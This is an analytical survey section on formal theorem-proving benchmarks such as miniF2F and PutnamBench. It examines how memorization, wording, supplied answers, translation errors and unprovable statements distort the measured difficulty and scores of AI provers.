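The gap between the AM-GM and Cauchy–Schwarz seeds grew from 14 points to 59, although the problems hadn't changed. If a benchmark labelled the first group easy and the second hard, the leak would look like a large difference in difficulty. The Type II results reveal the leak, because the prover learned to solve the seeds but hardly improved when the variables were squared or otherwise transformed. The MiniF2F-ALF results show no similar pattern, though its alterations are of different kinds, so the comparison is only rough.

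### Memorized solutions and brittleness to wording

A prover can fail on an altered problem because its success depends on wording, even if it never memorized the original. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote miniF2F statements into equivalent ones by reordering their parts, changing notation or doing elementary algebra. After the rewriting, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could almost never prove some theorems that it had previously proved in nearly every attempt. The problems' difficulty for humans should barely have changed, since the mathematics was the same.

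They recommend dividing the attempts among several wordings. If K wordings have success chances p₁ to p_K and each gets N/K attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)^{N/K}$$

Suppose a prover has a 30% chance per attempt of solving a problem under one wording and a 0.1% chance under another. With 32 attempts, it is almost certain to succeed on the first wording but has only about a 3% chance on the second. With 16 attempts at each, its chance of solving at least one is 99.7%. A benchmark that contained only the second wording would make the problem look very hard for the prover. Such accidents of wording would weaken the agreement between human and machine difficulty on individual problems, even if they cancelled out in the averages.

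If a prover is only sensitive to wording, equivalent rewrites should help about as often as they hurt, whereas if it has memorized the originals, they should mostly hurt. Worse results on rewrites don't prove memorization, though, because the original wording may be more natural or the rewrite may need an extra step. MiniF2F-ALF has this bias built in because its makers kept the variants that differed most from the originals.

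Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) did find a one-sided result in *MathAdv*, a benchmark of undergraduate and graduate problems. Experts rewrote 30 of the problems to look different while relying on the same mathematics, and most models solved the originals substantially more often. In one original, the task is to prove that all the weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle, and in the rewrite it is to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points. People who know the subject will see that these are the same, but a prover has to find the theorem that connects them or prove it. The numbers are also small, since the best prover in the main comparison solved 22% of the whole benchmark, which would be six or seven problems out of 30.

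PutnamBench seems to have no comparable test of provers. *claimcheck* (2026) alters its statements using five rules that preserve the meaning and four that change it, but does so to test whether formal statements match the original problems. For the rules that preserve meaning, *claimcheck* kept a new statement only if Lean proved it equivalent to the old one. The same check would have removed any false variants of true problems from MiniF2F-ALF. Provers could also attempt the altered PutnamBench statements, and their results by exam position would show whether success on early and late problems depends equally on the original wording.

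## How translation into formal language changes a problem's difficulty

A difficulty label describes a problem as people saw it in an exam or textbook, but a prover works on a formal translation of it. The translation can be easier than the original, for example if it includes the answer, or harder because Lean requires steps that people skip. Translators also make mistakes, and a 2025 audit found mismatches between the formal and informal versions of more than half of miniF2F's problems. After the auditors corrected these mismatches, every prover they tested solved fewer problems, and the strongest provers' results fell far more on AMC and IMO problems than on AIME problems.

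### Supplied answers

Problem 5 of the 1997 IMO is to find all pairs of positive integers x and y for which x raised to the power y² equals yˣ. In miniF2F, it looks like this:

```
theorem imo_1997_p5
  (x y : ℕ)
  (h₀ : 0 < x ∧ 0 < y)
  (h₁ : x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x) :
  (x, y) = (1, 1) ∨ (x, y) = (16, 2) ∨ (x, y) = (27, 3) := by
```

The statement lists the three solutions, so the prover only has to show that there are no others. It doesn't have to check that these three work. Zheng and colleagues treated all problems of this kind the same way, and they acknowledge that proving a given answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

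Including the answer in the formal statement makes a problem easier, but how much easier depends on the contest. In the IMO problem, trying small values of y soon turns up all three pairs, so most of the work was in the proof, which the prover still has to write. On the AMC and AIME, contestants submit only an answer, so the formal version gives the prover everything they were scored on but requires a proof they didn't have to write.

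Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, made two corrected versions of the benchmark, which together give an idea of how much the answers help. In v2s, they corrected the statements but left the answers in. In v2c, they also restored the contest wording of the AMC and IMO problems, so the prover has to find or choose the answer. The 1997 problem becomes:

```
abbrev imo_1997_p5_solution : Set (ℕ × ℕ) := sorry

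theorem imo_1997_p5
  (x y : ℕ) (h₀ : 1 ≤ x ∧ 1 ≤ y) :
  x ^ y ^ 2 = y ^ x ↔ (x, y) ∈ imo_1997_p5_solution := by
```

The prover replaces the placeholder "sorry" with a set of pairs and then proves the equivalence. Lean can't check whether the set is a real answer. A prover could define it as all pairs that satisfy the equation, which would make the theorem trivially true, so a person also has to check the answer.

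| Prover, 32 attempts | Original test set | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (small version) | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

Each prover solved 4 to 9 fewer problems on v2c than on v2s. If the whole drop was among the 65 AMC and IMO problems, success rates on those problems fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. The other corrections mattered more, because each prover solved 13 to 24 fewer problems on v2s than on the original, even though v2s still included the answers.

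Ospanov and colleagues report that after the changes, the two strongest provers solved about half as many IMO problems and 15–50% fewer AMC problems, while their AIME results hardly changed. The gap in difficulty between the AIME and the IMO therefore widened. Part of this widening occurred because v2c withholds answers only on AMC and IMO problems and still supplies them for AIME and MATH problems. For example, problem 4 of the 1990 AIME is to find the positive solution of an equation, but the goal in both corrected versions is to prove that x = 13. v2c therefore can't settle whether the AIME is harder than the AMC for provers that have to find the answer.

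Including answers in formal statements also complicates comparisons with models that work in prose. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-f, which proved about half of miniF2F's MATH algebra problems, with the larger GPT-3, which had answered 6.0% of MATH algebra problems in ordinary language. Even the `tidy` baseline proved about 30% of the miniF2F problems in that category. They saw the gap as a sign of how much proof automation helps, but GPT-3 had to find the answers, while GPT-f and `tidy` were given them in the formal statements.

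### Multiple choice and reading

Contestants on Problem 12 of the 2000 AMC 12 had to choose the largest possible value of AMC + AM + MC + CA from five options, given that A, M and C are non-negative integers that add up to 12. A contestant might guess that the numbers should be equal, calculate 112 from A = M = C = 4, and see that this is the largest option. The miniF2F version requires a proof that the expression is at most 112, which a contestant can get full marks without giving. It doesn't require the prover to find the numbers that reach 112.

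Translation can also make a multiple-choice problem harder. Problem 6 of the 2003 AMC 12B gives 2 and 6 as the second and fourth terms of a geometric sequence and asks which of five numbers could be the first term. One suitable sequence is enough to answer it. The original formal statement requires the prover to show that every sequence with those two terms has a first term of 2/√3 or −2/√3. In v2c, Ospanov and colleagues restored the contest's version, so the prover only has to show that a sequence exists for one of the five options.

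A problem described in words or pictures loses its first step when someone translates it into equations. One MATH problem asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. In miniF2F, the statement has four real numbers with b = a², a + b = 1, d = c², c + d = 1 and a ≠ c, and the goal is

$$\sqrt{(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2}=\sqrt{10}$$

In the original version, the translator gave the points coordinates and wrote the distance formula, so only algebra remains. The corrected version defines the curve and the line as sets of points in the plane, and the prover has to extract the equations itself.

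Sometimes the translator even takes a step of the solution. Problem 9 of the 2021 AMC 12B is to evaluate

$$\frac{\log_2 80}{\log_{40} 2}-\frac{\log_2 160}{\log_{20} 2}$$

The original formal statement has every logarithm already converted to the natural base. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the bases 2, 20 and 40, all three provers they mention failed. A student who knows that log₄₀ 2 = 1/log₂ 40 can do the conversion in one line. With a = log₂ 5, the expression becomes (4 + a)(3 + a) − (5 + a)(2 + a) = 2. The v2c statement printed in their paper mistakenly gives the five options as 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, while those in the contest include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The theorem is still provable because 2 is on both lists.

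### Problems left out of the benchmark

miniF2F has few geometry and combinatorics problems, so a score on its IMO tier mostly measures performance on algebra and number theory. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* lists 17 of the 20 IMO problems in the test set, and all 17 are in those two subjects. Fourteen of them date from before 1986.

Such a selection can greatly affect the score. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems at the 2024 IMO, but it would have had a perfect score on a set containing only the algebra and number theory problems.

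Selecting problems by subject can also hide a drop in success rate from easier to harder problems. LEAP did much worse on the Advanced problems of Lean-IMO-Bench than on the Basic ones, but it solved every algebra and number theory problem in both grades. If the benchmark had only those two subjects, LEAP's success rate wouldn't drop at all, and Numina-Lean-Agent's gap between the grades would shrink from 33 percentage points to 9. Aristotle's gap would hardly change, so the effect depends on which subjects a prover does worst on.

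Lean benchmarks may soon stop excluding geometry. In Zheng's forum thread of December 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that Lean could almost handle the statements and proofs of many IMO geometry problems, largely thanks to Joseph Myers. Newer benchmarks could therefore match the real exam better. LEAP solved only 2 of the 14 geometry problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, so Lean provers may well score lower on these newer benchmarks at first.

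### Calculations that a tactic can finish

Problem 5 of the 1987 AIME is to find 3x²y² for integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. The AIME allows an average of 12 minutes per problem, and contestants save time here by spotting a factorization:

$$(3x^2+1)(y^2-10)=507=3\cdot 13^2$$

The first factor isn't a multiple of 3, so it must be 1, 13 or 169. Only 13 gives whole numbers for both x and y, with x² = 4 and y² = 49, so the answer is 588.

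The factoring trick matters less in Lean. Since y² is at most 517, y lies between −22 and 22, and a tactic can check all 45 cases. Ospanov and colleagues found that the Kimina prover failed when its prompt included the factoring argument but succeeded when they replaced it with the case check. They attribute the improvement to a clearer informal proof. An equally plausible explanation is that checking cases may suit Lean better than factoring does, and one problem isn't enough to tell which is right. Their informal proof also has a gap. It derives y² ≤ 517 from the fact that squares aren't negative, which only gives y² ≤ 517 + 30x². The bound is correct, but it follows from the factorization that the case check was meant to avoid.

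Tactics help most when a problem is hard for people because of its calculations, and they do little when it depends on an unusual idea. This would weaken the agreement between human labels and provers' results on individual problems. It is unclear whether tactics also change how success rates vary with difficulty level. GPT-f's results in Metamath, which has no tactics, are too few to show this. It proved only four of the 130 MATH problems in the test set, two at level 1, one at level 3 and one at level 5. Successful proofs over the whole test set averaged about 20 steps in Metamath and 2.5 in Lean.

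### Steps that are short on paper

One MATH problem gives the value of an endlessly nested root:

$$\sqrt{x+\sqrt{x+\sqrt{x+\cdots}}}=9$$

Translation into Lean made one miniF2F problem partly harder and partly easier. The problem is to find x when √(x + √(x + √(x + ⋯))) = 9. A student sees that the expression contains a copy of itself, writes √(x + 9) = 9, and gets 72. Lean requires a precise meaning for the dots, so the formal statement uses a sequence in which each term is the square root of x plus the previous term, and assumes that the sequence tends to 9. The prover has to justify replacing a term with the limit, which the student does without thinking. But the original miniF2F version only requires a proof that 9 = √(x + 9), so the prover doesn't have to take the last step and solve for x.

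Mathlib may also lack a school definition, or use the same notation for something else. In another miniF2F problem, a real number r satisfies

$$r^{1/3}+\frac{1}{r^{1/3}}=3$$

and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. At school, the cube root of a negative number is negative, so r has to be positive. Mathlib's power function for real numbers follows a more general definition, which makes r^(1/3) equal to half the cube root of |r| when r is negative. As a result, r ≈ −143.6 also satisfies the equation, but r³ + 1/r³ is then about −3 million, so the formal statement was false. Ospanov and colleagues corrected it by defining the school version of the root inside the statement. A prover then has to unfold this definition before it can use Mathlib's theorems about powers. The Kimina prover managed to do so.

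Even when the library has everything necessary, a short argument can become long. In the 1997 IMO problem, one step is to show that y² divides x when y is smaller than x. On paper, the equation gives x^(y²) = yˣ < xˣ, so y² < x. Squaring the equation gives

$$(y^2)^x = x^{2y^2}$$

The left side is less than xˣ, so 2y² < x. Then (y²)ˣ divides xˣ, and therefore y² divides x. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* proves both inequalities, the first divisibility, and a comparison of prime factorizations as separate lemmas. Its proof of the whole problem takes 390 lines.

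The 17 miniF2F problems in that dataset have Lean proofs of 9 to 1,310 lines. A problem's position in the exam is a poor guide to the length of its proof. Problem 6 of 1981, in one of the hardest positions, takes 40 lines, while problem 1 of 1992, in one of the easiest, takes 480. When positions are grouped as easy (1 and 4), middle (2 and 5) and hard (3 and 6), their Spearman correlation with proof length is about 0.42. Proof length correlates more strongly with the year of the exam, at 0.77. A single IMO tier therefore combines old problems with short proofs and newer ones with much longer proofs, although a different author might have written shorter proofs for some of the problems.

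Long proofs were once almost impossible for provers. The dataset splits 13 of its IMO proofs into 1,329 lemmas, on which several provers were tested. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, from 2024, proved 84% of the lemmas with one- or two-line proofs, 9% of those with six to ten lines, and none of those with longer proofs. Later systems can handle much longer proofs. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph's longest successful proof on PutnamBench has 7,598 lines. For such systems, extra length mostly adds work, as it did for AxiomProver on the easier calculus problems of the 2025 Putnam.

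Writing in Lean can also change which problems are harder. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a correct argument in prose for 75.5% of the lemmas but a correct Lean proof for only 23.8%, even with up to ten rounds of feedback from Lean. In prose, the lemmas for problem 2 of the 1965 IMO were clearly easier than those for problem 6 of the 1983 IMO. The model solved 71 of 73 (97%) for the 1965 problem and 34 of 53 (64%) for the 1983 problem. The order reversed in Lean, where it solved 12 of the 1965 lemmas (16%) and 18 of the 1983 lemmas (34%).

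The longest delays are probably in research mathematics. In Zheng's thread, Buzzard estimated that Mathlib had only just become large enough to state the main result of his doctoral thesis, which was then 30 years old. Stating the main intermediate results was still a long way off.

### How corrections changed miniF2F scores

Ospanov and colleagues changed more than 300 of the 488 Lean statements in miniF2F's test and validation sets. They describe 88 of the originals as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, meaning that the goal had changed substantially. Another 16 were impossible to prove, some because of a missing pair of brackets or the wrong Mathlib function. The next table shows how many test-set problems two provers solved before and after the v2s corrections. The second-to-last row is calculated by subtraction and assumes that the groups don't overlap.

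| Original statement | Problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | Goedel-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40 | 36, then 29 | 37, then 33 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37, then 27 | 42, then 36 |
| Impossible to prove | 13 | 0, then 5 | 0, then 8 |
| All others | 146 | 106, then 105 | 121, then 104 |
| Whole test set | 244 | 179, then 166 | 200, then 181 |

The simplified statements explain the whole decline for DeepSeek's prover. Most of the 19 problems that Goedel-Prover-V2 lost were among statements that the audit had not classed as simplified or unprovable. Many of these statements must also have new wording, because the three groups contain only 185 of the more than 300 changed statements. Sensitivity to wording, which Olejniczak and colleagues found in other tests, or memorized solutions to the original statements could explain the loss.

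Because 13 statements in the original test set were impossible to prove, no prover could have scored more than 231 of 244, or 94.7%, on it. Seed-Prover's 243 must therefore include corrected versions of at least 12 of these problems. A failure on the original version may also have been unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

Correcting a formal statement can make the prover's task less like the contestant's. In the formal version of problem 4 of the 1990 AIME, three hypotheses guaranteed that the fractions in the equation had no zero denominators. Ospanov and colleagues removed them because the original problem doesn't state them. Every contestant would take them for granted, since the equation would otherwise be meaningless. But Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the prover now has to rule out cases with a zero denominator, which no contestant would have considered.

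The audit also tested a complete pipeline that starts with the problem in ordinary language. A translation model called an autoformalizer gets up to 128 attempts to write the formal statement, and a prover gets 32 attempts to prove it. People then compare the theorem with the original problem and give no credit if it is excessively simplified. In the paper's summary, the best result on the original benchmark is about 36% in one place and 40% in another, and the best result on the corrected benchmark is 70%. These figures come from different provers. The following results are all for Goedel-Prover-V2 with the Kimina autoformalizer.

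| | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean accepted the proof | 77.5% | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| The proof also earned credit for the original problem | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |

The score with credit rose by about 20 percentage points even though Lean accepted slightly fewer proofs. On the original test set, 69 of the 189 accepted proofs earned no credit because they proved an excessively simplified problem, compared with only 11 of 181 on v2s. The rise therefore reflects better problem statements rather than better proving. Supplied answers probably account for part of it, because v2s also includes them in the informal text, so a formal statement that contains the answer is a faithful translation. They can't account for all of it, since the score on v2c is still 12 points higher than on the original.

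An autoformalizer can also solve part of the problem. When Ospanov and colleagues gave o4-mini the 1960 IMO inequality without its solution, the model worked out the answer and put it into the formal statement. Any prover given this statement would have had an easier problem than the contestants did.

### Faulty statements and unsolved problems

Some early claims of solving IMO problems relied on formal statements that were easier than the originals. *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* examines two such statements, whose proofs the developers of the first DeepSeek-Prover presented as successes in 2024. The one labelled IMO 2009 P3 had an error that made its assumptions contradictory. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the prover only had to derive one. The one labelled IMO 2016 P5 required a proof that at least one solution exists, while the original required a proof that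 infinitely many do.

Errors like these raise the success rate on hard problems, while errors that make a statement impossible to prove lower it. Impossible statements are easier to find once provers are strong. In Zheng's thread, Myers wondered whether a PutnamBench problem that AI systems fail to solve might be misstated, and whether the benchmark's maintainers had used the list of unsolved problems to look for errors.

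How good a signal this is depends on the prover. Suppose that a share u of the statements are impossible to prove and that a prover solves a share q of the others. The chance that an unsolved problem is impossible as stated is then

$$\frac{u}{u+(1-u)(1-q)}$$

If 4% of the formal statements are unsound and cannot be proved, the probability that a failed problem is one of them is about 5% for a prover that solves 14% of the sound problems, 29% for one that solves 90%, and 81% for one that solves 99%. Failure is almost no evidence of an unsound statement when the prover is weak, but it is a good reason to check the statement when the prover solves nearly everything else.

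Aleph's results fit Myers's suggestion. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph, which had both the English text and the Lean statement, found errors in 28 PutnamBench problems. The company's staff checked the corrections by hand, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28. At least 12 of the 35 problems left unsolved after Aleph's second run (34%) had faulty statements, compared with at most 16 of the 637 it had already solved (2.5%). Still, at least 19 of the 35 were solvable without a correction, so most of the unsolved problems were hard rather than misstated.

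The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Aleph worked longest on the problems it couldn't solve and so had more chances to find errors in them. A quick proof gives little reason to compare the formal statement with the English text. Checking only unsolved problems would therefore miss errors that make problems easier, leaving scores slightly too high.

Automated checks can't yet reliably identify faulty translations. Zheng Yuan of the Seed-Prover team told Myers that a language model had flagged some PutnamBench statements as faulty, but that people had done little to verify its judgements. Ospanov and colleagues found that such judges can approve faulty translations and reject correct ones. With 128 attempts per problem, an automated judge approved 97.5% of one autoformalizer's translations of the miniF2F test set, while human experts approved 62.7%. With a single attempt by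 the Kimina autoformalizer, the judge approved 58.6% and the experts 88.1%.

### Translation without any proof

All of these effects mix the difficulty of a problem's mathematics with the difficulty of expressing it. *ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) tested the difficulty of expression almost on its own. Five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, translated formal statements between Lean and three other proof assistants (Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light). The statements came from the 316 miniF2F problems that exist in all four languages. Each model had one attempt per problem in each of the 12 directions, for a total of 60 attempts per problem. An attempt succeeded if the target system accepted the statement, and no proof was required.

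| Source | Problems | Accepted translations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 202 | 2,359 of 12,120 | 19.5% |
| Custom exercises | 42 | 389 of 2,520 | 15.4% |
| AMC | 61 | 554 of 3,660 | 15.1% |
| AIME | 10 | 99 of 600 | 16.5% |
| IMO | 1 | 6 of 60 | 10.0% |

The AMC figure is 14.8% in the paper's text, but the counts give 15.1%. Either way, the models did about equally well on AMC and AIME statements. The IMO result is weak evidence about contest tiers, because all 60 attempts were at the same problem. Requiring a version in all four languages had removed almost every IMO problem from the benchmark.

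The target language mattered much more than the tier. Across all the statements in the study, including some from outside miniF2F, 4–9% of translations into Lean succeeded, depending on the source language, compared with 15–26% for the other three targets. An accepted translation could also have the wrong meaning. Wu and colleagues used a fixed set of tactics to try to derive each of the 322 accepted Lean translations of miniF2F statements from its reference statement, and the reference from the translation. Both derivations worked for only 174 translations, or 54%. The rest may still be correct, since the tactics may have missed a valid derivation, but in 16 cases they derived the translation from the reference and not the reverse, which suggests that the translation was too weak.

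Libraries seem to be a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 translated 29.7% of complete proof files that contained all their own definitions, but only 5.2% of files that relied on existing libraries. The library files were also much longer, and longer proofs were generally harder to translate. This link between length and difficulty limits what the similar AMC and AIME results can show about provers. Contest statements are short at every tier, but harder problems often have longer proofs, so the extra work of writing in Lean could still increase with human difficulty.
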